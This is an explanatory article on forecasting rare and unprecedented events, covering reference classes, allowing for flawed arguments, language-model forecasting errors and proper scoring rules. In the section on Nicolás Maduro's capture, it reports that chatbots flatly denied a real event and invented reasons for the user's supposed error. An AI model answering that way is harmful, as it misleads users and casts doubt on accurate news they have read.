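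A forecaster should be much more wary of a ceiling taken from the local record. Before 2011, Japan's official hazard map put the largest earthquake to expect off Tohoku, in northeast Japan, at about magnitude 7.7. The March 2011 earthquake there had a magnitude of 9.1, and it and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. *General theory of the modified Gutenberg-Richter law for large seismic moments* explains that until a great earthquake happens, the data can look as if the distribution stops just above the largest one so far. According to Kagan and Jackson, a simple test on the wider region's record would have shown that much larger earthquakes were likely. *Distribution of Maximum Earthquake Magnitudes in Future Time Intervals* (2009) finds that small changes in the data alter estimates of the absolute maximum, and recommends estimating the largest earthquake in a fixed future period instead.

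Near misses can take the place of smaller events. Suppose an airport has never had a runway collision but has had 40 incidents in 20 years in which two aircraft were on the same runway. If one in 200 such incidents elsewhere ended in a collision, the airport's two incidents a year imply a collision risk of 2 × 1/200, or 1% a year. The one-in-200 rate is the weak point because it depends on the choice of reference class and on how carefully other airports report their incidents. The airport's own reporting matters too. If it starts reporting incidents more honestly, its estimated risk will rise even if its actual risk has not changed.

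### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on the risks of global catastrophe, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ask what to make of a report that puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) answer that the report gives only the probability of the disaster if its argument is sound. The overall probability has two parts:

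P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. Then:

- The first part is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion.
- The second part is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
- The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

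Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a flaw in the report. For the total to stay near one in a billion, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be at most about one in a million. But someone with grounds for that figure must have thought the disaster extremely unlikely even without the report.

Ord and colleagues base their figure of one in a thousand partly on retractions. Journals in the medical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range probably underestimates the rate of serious flaws. People also get simple arithmetic wrong, even when a patient's life may depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that staff make dosing errors in 1% to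 2% of cases.

The paper divides errors into those of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The same omission today would be a modelling error. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each kind of error separately, but shouldn't assume that the errors are independent.

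A long argument is a poor basis for a tiny probability, as a safety report on a particle accelerator in New York shows. Physicists had worried that its collisions might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. The report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. Five years after the accelerator started, other researchers found a gap in the argument, though correcting it didn't reveal a serious danger.

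The adjustment depends heavily on the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. It should roughly equal the probability the forecaster would have given the disaster without seeing the argument, so the forecaster still has to estimate it using reference classes, stages and extrapolation. For events with no plausible mechanism, such as the world ending because someone drops a pencil, this probability is tiny, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world.

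Some very small probabilities are sound. A lottery ticket can have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and thousands of past draws support the argument for that figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was less than 10^-40, but no such record supports that figure.

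An estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. The objection that an unknown error could just as well make the true probability lower is therefore correct only for moderate estimates. Even if there is a 90% chance that this whole approach is wrong and one should simply believe the report, the estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. That is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

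Additional arguments reduce the problem if they fail for different reasons. The collider's safety report argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even if they could shed it, the survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail for the black holes to be dangerous. Asking the same language model for three arguments is less helpful, because one error learned in training could undermine all of them.

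This step changes most forecasts very little. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it would raise 10% to perhaps 10.001%. It matters when a model's reasoning leads to a tiny probability, such as 0.0001%. If one in 200 such chains of reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the model would give the event a 2% chance without that reasoning, the answer should be at least 0.01%, which is 100 times higher. Similarly, someone who is 95% sure that a magnitude 10 earthquake can't happen, but would otherwise expect one every 475 to 1,750 years, should give it a probability between 0.03% and 0.1% over ten years, rather than 0%.

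### Events that nobody would be left to record

The accelerator's safety argument had a gap because it used as evidence the Earth's survival of billions of years of cosmic rays, which strike with more energy than any accelerator produces. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that observers would find their own planet intact even if such collisions destroyed most planets, since nobody lives on the destroyed ones. The record of survival would look the same whether the risk was high or low, so Laplace's rule can't be used on it.

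To correct for this, they used a model of when planets form. If these disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that the disasters are rare. Ord and colleagues report that the corrected risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year, though the correction could itself contain errors. Forecasters can also use records that don't depend on anyone's survival, such as craters on the Moon. The estimate above needs no such correction, because seismologists would survive an earthquake of magnitude 9.6 and record it.

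### When to give a range

A single figure doesn't show how much an estimate depends on the choices behind it. A forecaster could give 6% both for a record earthquake and for a factory fault found in 6% of a million tested parts, but a new study of the corner magnitude could easily move the earthquake estimate to 4% or 9%. Someone deciding whether to pay for that study needs to know that the estimate could change this much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people who can't avoid a choice have to use them anyway.

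A range is useful only if the forecaster explains what it means. The range from 4% to 9% covers the answers under different assumptions about how the line bends. It isn't a 95% confidence interval, which would also have to include the uncertainty in the count of five. A model could avoid criticism by giving every question a range of 1% to 50%, but ranges that wide wouldn't be informative.

Bets and most scoring rules require one number. For a single event, it should be the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by their plausibility. If corners of 9.0 and 10.2 were equally plausible, the average would be about 4.3%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale would be 0.3%, which gives far too little weight to the possibility that the risk is high. It is usually best to report the average, the range, and the assumption that affects the estimate most.

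### An AI forecast of the end of the common cold

In June 2026, a philanthropic project called Intercept announced that it would spend $500 million to reduce respiratory infections. Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computation, the system answered 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5% to 10%, depending on the wording.

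FutureSearch describes the main obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of work on vaccines has failed. Intercept expects its products to take at least five to seven years to reach the market, and people may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly for a mild illness. The United States also doesn't measure colds well enough to confirm that they have halved.

The failed vaccines are a reference class with no successes, and the explanation doesn't mention a wider one. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026), the announcement by Intercept's founders, suggests one by comparing colds to cholera, typhoid and dysentery, which clean water and medicine made rare in much of the world within decades. That class favours the project, but the founders picked only successes, and 14 years is less than "decades". A fair count would take all large campaigns against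 common infections, including those that failed, and check how many halved the disease within 14 years.

FutureSearch describes its obstacles as a "conjunctive chain" of requirements that must all succeed, but doesn't give a probability for any of them. Four independent requirements would need about 51% each to give a combined probability of 7%. But these are clearly not independent, because a spray that works well would attract more users, and a dramatic fall in colds would be easier to measure. If success with the science and the schedule raised the last two requirements to 65% each, the combined probability would be about 11%. Measurement also differs from the other requirements, because colds could halve without anyone being able to prove it, so the forecast should specify whether it is about colds halving or about someone proving that they did.

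The chain also omits some routes, because it relies on Intercept's own schedule and other groups could succeed first. University of Maryland's *Clinical Trial* describes a trial of a weekly nasal spray designed to work against many viruses, and Stanford Bio-X reports a vaccine that protected mice against several viruses and bacteria. Neither is close to halving colds across a country, but each raises the total probability a little.

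Combining methods could matter more. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* says that sprays or air cleaning alone would need extremely high uptake, and its benchmark is fire sprinklers, which about 40% of American commercial buildings have. If 40% of people used a product that prevented 75% of their colds, roughly Intercept's target, colds would fall by 30%. If air cleaning then prevented 30% of the rest, the total fall would be 51%, much more than either method would achieve alone.

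FutureSearch extrapolates from the COVID lockdowns, when infections with rhinoviruses, the most common cause of colds, fell only modestly and soon recovered. This is good evidence that changes in behaviour won't be enough. It is weaker evidence about a drug or cleaner air, which don't depend on people staying at home.

Allowing for a mistake in the argument changes an estimate of 7% only slightly. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of success in that case, the estimate rises to 8.3%. The three forecasters' agreement doesn't rule out such a mistake, because they could all have read the same public sources and missed the same routes. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that a good record carries over to truly strange events. He does not accept the two systems' low figures for the AI treaty.

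The most important gap may be in FutureSearch's last sentence, which calls the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". It isn't clear whether the 7% includes the possibility of such acceleration. If it doesn't, and acceleration has a 30% chance of arriving in time and would raise the chance of success to 25%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 12%. The 30% and 25% are guesses, but a user could ask FutureSearch for its own estimates of both.

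## Errors language models make about unfamiliar events

Reference classes and stages are useful only if the model is answering the user's actual question. Because a language model predicts text, it may respond to an unusual question with the answer to a similar but common one, and with confidence that is justified only for the common one. This can make its probability too low or too high. The model may also make other errors, such as trusting a rumour or counting it twice.

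### Answering a more familiar question

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat. Switching to the remaining door then wins the car 2/3 of the time.

In one variant of the Monty Hall problem, the host doesn't know where the car is, opens one of the other two doors at random, and happens to show a goat. A model that recognises the puzzle but misses the change will answer 2/3 for the probability that switching wins, with a polished explanation that is correct for the original. The correct probability is 1/2. In 300 games with this host, the contestant picks the car about 100 times, and the host then always shows a goat. In the other 200, the host reveals the car about 100 times and a goat about 100 times. So a goat appears in about 200 games, and switching wins about 100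 of them.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes a forecasting version of this mistake, called definition drift. A model correctly answered yes to the question "Will MATS applications open in March?", which referred to an academic programme. The researchers then added news articles to the prompt, many of which were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The model switched to no, because registration for the trucking show opens months before March.

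In both cases, the sign of the error is that the explanation depends on something that isn't in the question, such as a host who knows where the car is. Karkar and Chopra's prompt asked the model to restate the question first, but the model still drifted from it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, telling models to repeat, re-read or rephrase the question didn't reliably improve their forecasts either. Writing out the full name of the programme would probably work better, though Karkar and Chopra don't report testing it.

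### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country, as Fortune (2026) reported that day. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about the attack. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes ChatGPT as answering, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the attack. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

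ChatGPT's first error was that it didn't search. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it had no other way to learn about the event. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automated system decides when a chatbot should do it. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and spent less computation on it. If the system flagged the question because it sounded strange, it reduced computation on the kind of question that needed more.

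The second error was to assume that an event had not happened because the training data did not mention it. A lack of news reports is evidence only about the period the news covers. ChatGPT's training data would have contained no report of an event in January 2026 whether or not it happened, so the lack of a report was not evidence either way.

Even without a search, a flat denial was unjustified. The capture had a partial precedent in Panama, which the United States invaded in December 1989. Its ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered two weeks later and stood trial in Miami, though Panama is far smaller than Venezuela and American troops were already stationed there. A model might have given a 1 in 200 chance that American forces would capture Maduro in the 16 months after its training cutoff. But people ask about a president's capture far more often when it has happened, so the user's question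 is evidence that it did. If they ask 100 times as often, the probability rises to 33%. Both numbers are guesses, but they would have to be far too high for a flat denial to be justified.

Finally, ChatGPT invented reasons for the user's supposed mistake, including "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", without any evidence of what the user had read. Perplexity's answer did much the same. Both answers read like articles that debunk false rumours, which are very common, so pattern completion is a plausible cause. This error may do the most harm, because it gives people who have read accurate news a reason to distrust it.

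Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. CJR considers them a product defect, because its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. But Marcus found that the problem had disappeared within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched it, so the later answer may not show how ChatGPT normally handles such questions. A training cutoff can explain why a model lacks information but not why it answers with certainty, so CJR still has the better argument about the cause.

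A chatbot's denial of a recent event is doubtful if it cites no recent source. Perplexity denied the invasion outright before mentioning that its information was from late 2025. The remedy is to tell the chatbot to search and to give the date of each source. There is good evidence that searching helps in general. *Automated Oracle*, by the newsletter writer accelxr, reports that a forecasting system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.361 on prediction-market questions without search and 0.100 with it. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

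### Genuine news that a model calls fake

Searching doesn't always help a model recognise real events. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, had GPT-4o check short news videos in two ways. One checker looked for contradictions and signs of editing in the video itself, and the other searched the web for evidence. A much smaller model, trained on labelled videos, then combined their opinions into a verdict. One of the two test sets had 200 genuine videos and 99 fake ones:

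| Who judged | Genuine videos called fake | Fake videos called genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Content checker | 72 of 200 | 45 of 99 |
| Web-search checker | 101 of 200 | 14 of 99 |
| Trained judge | 22 of 200 | 18 of 99 |

The checker with web access rejected half of the genuine videos. The reason is unclear from these counts, but the checker may have made ChatGPT's mistake of treating a lack of confirmation as evidence against the event. People write mostly about what is surprising or important, so a minor accident may leave little trace online even if someone filmed it.

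A rejection deserves little weight if the only reasons for it are that the event sounds unlikely or that the model found no other report of it. The trained judge removed most of the false alarms while missing only four more fakes than the web-search checker. But it needs labelled examples, which are scarce for events without precedent. Luo and colleagues also note that it can fail when both checkers agree on the wrong answer.

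### When news makes a forecast worse

Outside information can also push a forecast too far. Karkar and Chopra gave 150 prediction-market questions from the first half of 2025 to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news extracts from before the question's creation date. There were 25 questions in each category, and the table averages the four models:

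| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Overall, accuracy fell slightly with news added, from 64% to 62%. GPT-5 improved from 63% to 66%, while the other three models lost two to four points. The categories are small, and all four models answered the same 25 questions, so a few misleading articles could account for much of the drop in entertainment. The results show that adding news doesn't always improve forecasts, but they don't show that news is harmful.

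Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are probably unreliable because the models seem to have used "confidence" in two ways. One "no" came with a confidence of 0.85, apparently meaning an 85% chance of "no". Another came with 0.34, which looks like a 34% chance of "yes". This would explain why GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than a constant forecast of 50% would get.

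Besides definition drift, they identify two ways in which news misled the models. In *rumour overweighting*, a model treats speculation as a decision. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model answered no with a confidence of 0.85. It then read headlines suggesting that tariffs were "likely" to reach 150%, and switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65. The question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline, and they weren't.

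*Recency bias* means giving the latest headlines more weight than the longer record. A model gave the S&P 500 share index a 34% chance of being above 6,050 on 13 June, then 54% after reading about record highs. The index finished below that level. This example is weaker because either probability could be reasonable for an index already close to 6,000, and one outcome can't show which was better. The tariff forecast is more clearly a mistake because the model did not distinguish talk of a policy from the policy itself.

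With both errors, the model's explanation tends to quote recent headlines and no longer mention how often such events happen. A user can detect the errors, though not correct them, by asking for the forecast with and without the news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) asks a model the same question first without news and then with a dated article, and measures the change in its probability. A large change after an article that contains only speculation suggests one of these errors.

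Filtering the news is a more direct remedy. accelxr describes a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which unfiltered news made forecasts worse than no news. The researchers then had one model select the relevant articles and another review past forecasting errors to improve the selection. Telling a model to distrust news would be risky, because models can also change their forecasts too little in response to evidence from after their training cutoff, as Xu and colleagues note in their survey.

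### One fact counted several times

A rumour becomes more misleading when many outlets repeat it. Suppose a model gives a minister a 5% chance of resigning this month, and then reads a rumour that is three times as likely to appear if the resignation is coming as if it isn't. The probability should rise to about 14%. If the model reads the same rumour in five articles and treats them as independent, it will arrive at about 93%.

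Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, built a forecasting system that tries to prevent this. It extracts claims about cause and effect from documents and links them into chains that lead to the outcome in question. Each chain has a strength between 0 and 1. The system then combines them in four steps:

1. Separate the chains that make the event more likely from those that make it less likely.
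2. Within each group, start with the strongest chain and drop any later one that shares too many of its links with a chain already kept.
3. Combine the rest by multiplying together (1 − strength) for each chain and subtracting the product from 1.
4. Convert the totals for and against into a probability, which is 50% when they are equal.

If the only evidence is one chain with a strength of 0.4, the result is 70%. If three copies of that chain got past the second step, their combined strength would be 0.78 and the result 89%. The system then averages this probability with the language model's own forecast, giving the chains more weight when both sides have many strong ones.

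To test the method, the researchers measured *calibration error*. They grouped forecasts by probability, compared the average forecast in each group with how often the events happened, and averaged the gaps. With the model DeepSeek-V3, removing the whole procedure for combining chains raised the error in all eight sets of questions, from 8.1 to 10.4 percentage points on average. This suggests that the procedure helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from dropping duplicates, because the researchers removed the other steps at the same time.

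On the four main sets of questions in the same experiments, simply adding retrieved documents to the prompt lowered the accuracy of all three models tested by 6 to 13 percentage points. It improved the calibration of only one, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Without such a system, readers can look for articles that share a quotation, a figure or an unnamed official. They can also ask the model to trace each report to its original source and count each source once. CHAIN does something similar, but the experiments don't show whether a plain instruction would work.

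### Detailed scenarios

A detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely, but adding details can't make the story more likely. For example, a government can't be more likely to fall because of a failed coffee harvest than to fall for any reason. People often get this wrong, and a model trained on their writing might too.

The prompt study gives little sign that imagining an event raises a model's forecast. When one prompt told models to imagine that the event had happened and explain how, and then to imagine that it hadn't, their average forecast was 47%, compared with 45% for a plain question. Another prompt, which asked for several different scenarios, gave 44%. But both prompts covered both outcomes, so the effects of the stories may have cancelled out. The results may not apply when a user describes only one frightening scenario in detail.

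The clearest sign of the error is that a model gives the detailed version of an event a higher probability than the plain one. Asking for both probabilities in the same conversation makes the error easier to spot and may prevent it. Filbry and colleagues found far fewer contradictions when they put related forecasting questions in one conversation, though they weren't studying the effect of vivid detail.

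### Longer reasoning

Xu and colleagues write that reasoning models have a higher calibration error on prediction-market questions because long deliberation raises their confidence without adding evidence. They cite *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), in which Nel tested five models on 300 questions from the betting site Kalshi, whose outcomes all came after the models' training cutoffs. The calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

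These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" should therefore give a figure below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once:

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50 | Published calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
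| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |

GPT-5.2 almost certainly stated its confidence in its answer, so the scoring treated "95% sure of no" as a 95% forecast of "yes". Three of the other models seem to have done this some of the time. The last column avoids the problem by comparing each model's confidence in its answer, whether yes or no, with how often it was right. On that measure GPT-5.2 was still clearly overconfident, but no more than Qwen. Nel also compares different models rather than the same model with more and less reasoning, so the study can't show that reasoning caused the errors.

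Two studies that varied the amount of reasoning within a model provide better evidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well models judge experts' confidence in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets consistently made the models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Between the lowest level and the highest, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Since every answer was wrong, this means the models became more confident in their wrong answers. It doesn't show that their overall calibration worsened, because more confidence in correct answers would be an improvement.

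Neither study used forecasts, and reasoning does help with some parts of forecasting. Models in earlier experiments updated their probabilities much more accurately when they wrote down the counts and did the calculation. Reasoning may have helped them because they had numbers to work with, whereas a model that thinks longer about an election may only produce more arguments for its first guess. Xu and colleagues describe research on models' activations which found that many forecasts are largely settled before the written reasoning begins, though they caution that this doesn't mean all the reasoning is after-the-fact justification.

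If a model's confidence rises during its reasoning without any new fact or calculation, a search is probably more useful than further reasoning. In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, reasoning models judged climate experts' confidence correctly 48.7% of the time, while models that could search reached 89.3%. The gain should be smaller for forecasts, because a search can find what experts think about the climate but not who will win next year's election.

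### What a better prompt can do

Many of these remedies are extra instructions in the prompt, and the evidence that such instructions help is weak. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers compared 38 prompts, one of which just asked for a percentage. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions about events in late 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. In the main analysis, none of the other 37 prompts significantly beat the plain one. Warning the models to be careful about overconfidence changed the Brier score by an estimated 0.000.

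Two prompts made forecasts significantly worse. One told the models to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one, which raised the Brier score by 0.033. The other told them to use Bayesian reasoning, which raised it by 0.030. These results are consistent with the protein experiments, because the researchers there supplied the numbers to calculate with, and a correct calculation can't make up for bad inputs.

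Two prompts about base rates came closest to helping. One asked how often similar events had happened in the past, and the other asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. In a simpler secondary analysis, these prompts lowered the Brier score by 0.016 and 0.019, from an average just over 0.2. A second study combined the most promising prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but again found no reliable improvement. A long prompt written by expert forecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made the results worse.

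These models are old, and they couldn't search. The forecasts also averaged about 45%, so few concerned events that seemed nearly impossible. For such events, a prompt could correct a large error and barely change the Brier score. If a model lowers its forecast from 1% to 0.01% and the event doesn't happen, the score improves by only 0.0001.

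## Scoring forecasts of rare events

A score should reward forecasters for stating what they believe, but some obvious scores fail to do this for rare events. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes that an event has a 2% chance can expect a penalty of 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.039, for answering 2%, but only 0.02 for answering 0%. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by answering 0% to every question about a rare event. Counting correct yes-or-no answers has a similar flaw, because a forecaster who always answers "no" about such events will be right 98% of the time.

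A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other answer gives a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, give a short proof for the Brier score. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

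q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when f equals q. The other term, (f − q)², is the *excess Brier score*, the expected loss beyond that of a forecaster who states the true probability.

### Errors near zero

The excess Brier score depends only on the distance between f and q, which is small whenever both are near zero. A forecast of 5% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% is 50 times too high, but it adds only 0.049², or about 0.0024, to the expected score. A forecast of 50% for an event with a true probability of 54.9% adds the same amount, though hardly anyone would mind that error.

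The Brier score also favours forecasts of zero. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an event with a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to an estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. For such an event, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast above 0.2%.

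The Brier score is a poor choice when decisions depend on small probabilities. If a town should evacuate whenever the risk exceeds 1%, confusing 0.1% with 5% leads to the wrong decision, even though the two forecasts have nearly the same expected Brier score. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from similar cases that the score is an unreliable way to choose the better of two forecasts. This goes too far, since a forecaster who states the true probabilities still has the best expected score.

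### Excess bits

The log score depends on ratios, so it registers these errors better. The expected loss from a wrong forecast takes three steps to derive:

1. If the event happens, the log score is −log₂ f, and if it doesn't, the score is −log₂(1 − f). The forecaster's expected score is therefore −q log₂ f − (1 − q) log₂(1 − f).
2. Someone who stated the true probability would expect −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).
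3. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives

excess bits = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when f equals q and positive otherwise.

| True probability | Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the event happens one time in 20, and each time the forecaster loses 5.64 bits more than someone who said 5%. That averages 0.28 bits per question, and the forecaster recovers 0.07 of this when the event doesn't happen. In the first row, the forecaster loses about 0.07 bits on almost every question but never loses much on any one of them.

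Calculating excess bits requires knowing the true probability. For real events, one can instead compare two forecasters' average log scores on the same questions. The amount in step 2 is the same for both, so the difference between their scores estimates the difference in their excess bits.

### Forecasts of zero and clipping

If a model forecasts 0% for an event that then happens, its average log score becomes infinite, however good its other forecasts are. This is a reasonable penalty for breaking Cromwell's rule, but it makes the average useless for comparing models.

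Testers therefore often *clip* forecasts, replacing any below some minimum with the minimum. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) clip at 0.1% and 99.9% in *ForecastBench-Sim*, a test that uses simulated worlds, so a forecast of 0% gets a penalty of 9.97 bits if the event happens. The clipped score is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because a model whose estimate is 0.01% can answer 0% and get the same score. A perfect forecast of one in a million also gets the same score as a forecast of 0.1%, so a test that clips at 0.1% can't show which model is better at estimating such small risks.

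Wrongly recorded outcomes cause a similar problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search service determined the answers to forecasting questions. If the service gets 1% of answers wrong, it will report that an event with a true probability of 0.1% happened about 1.1% of the time. A forecaster will then get the best expected log score by answering 1.1%, which is 11 times too high.

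### Choosing which errors to punish

Some users mind underestimates more than overestimates. A company may want to know how often a language model will produce a particular harmful output, for example, and would rather have a false alarm than a missed danger. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a score for such cases, where the probabilities lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000:

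loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = f

The integral runs over every probability t between the truth and the forecast, and the user chooses α. A higher α gives more weight to the smallest probabilities, so underestimates cost more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite for a forecast of 0. To make a tenfold error cost about the same for every event, Parulekar and Liu also multiply the loss by q^(α − 2). With ε close to zero, the losses are as follows (the units differ between rows, so only numbers in the same row are comparable):

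| α | Similar to | Forecast 10 times too low | Forecast 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The second row shows that the log score can penalize an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. For an event with a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 10% adds 0.10 bits to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 0.1% adds only 0.02. The forecast would have to fall to about three in a million to add as much as the 10% forecast does.

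The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a given token, using true frequencies from about four billion random inputs. Their own method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A user should therefore choose α before seeing the results. The weighting also requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for elections or wars.

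### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model gives each of many events a 0.1% chance, and a critic suspects that the true rate is 1%. Even if none of the events happens, the critic can still be right. By the rule of three, about 300 events must all fail to happen before we can reject a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 before we can reject a rate of 0.1%.

Comparing two forecasters can take even more questions. If the true rate is 1%, and one forecaster always says 1% while the other always says 2%, the better one leads by only 0.0045 bits per question on average. A tester would need roughly 4,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 questions are enough to detect an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score over a prediction market, but an advantage that large is hardly possible for events this rare.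 If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster would have to say more than 15% to lose by that much.

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose 300 banks each have a 1% chance of failing this year, but fail only in a financial crisis. If a crisis has a 5% chance of happening and would destroy a fifth of the banks, there is a 95% chance that no bank fails, and the 300 questions provide little more evidence than one. Shared causes can also make a reckless forecaster look skilled. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of questions about American politics that all depend on an election with even odds. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and a better chance of coming first than a forecaster who gives each candidate a 50% chance.

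Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasts' scores, and expressing no preference if the interval includes zero. Rare events provide so little data that this will often be the correct result. Researchers can collect more events by rerunning a simulated world thousands of times, but they can't do this with real history.

### Pooling unlike questions

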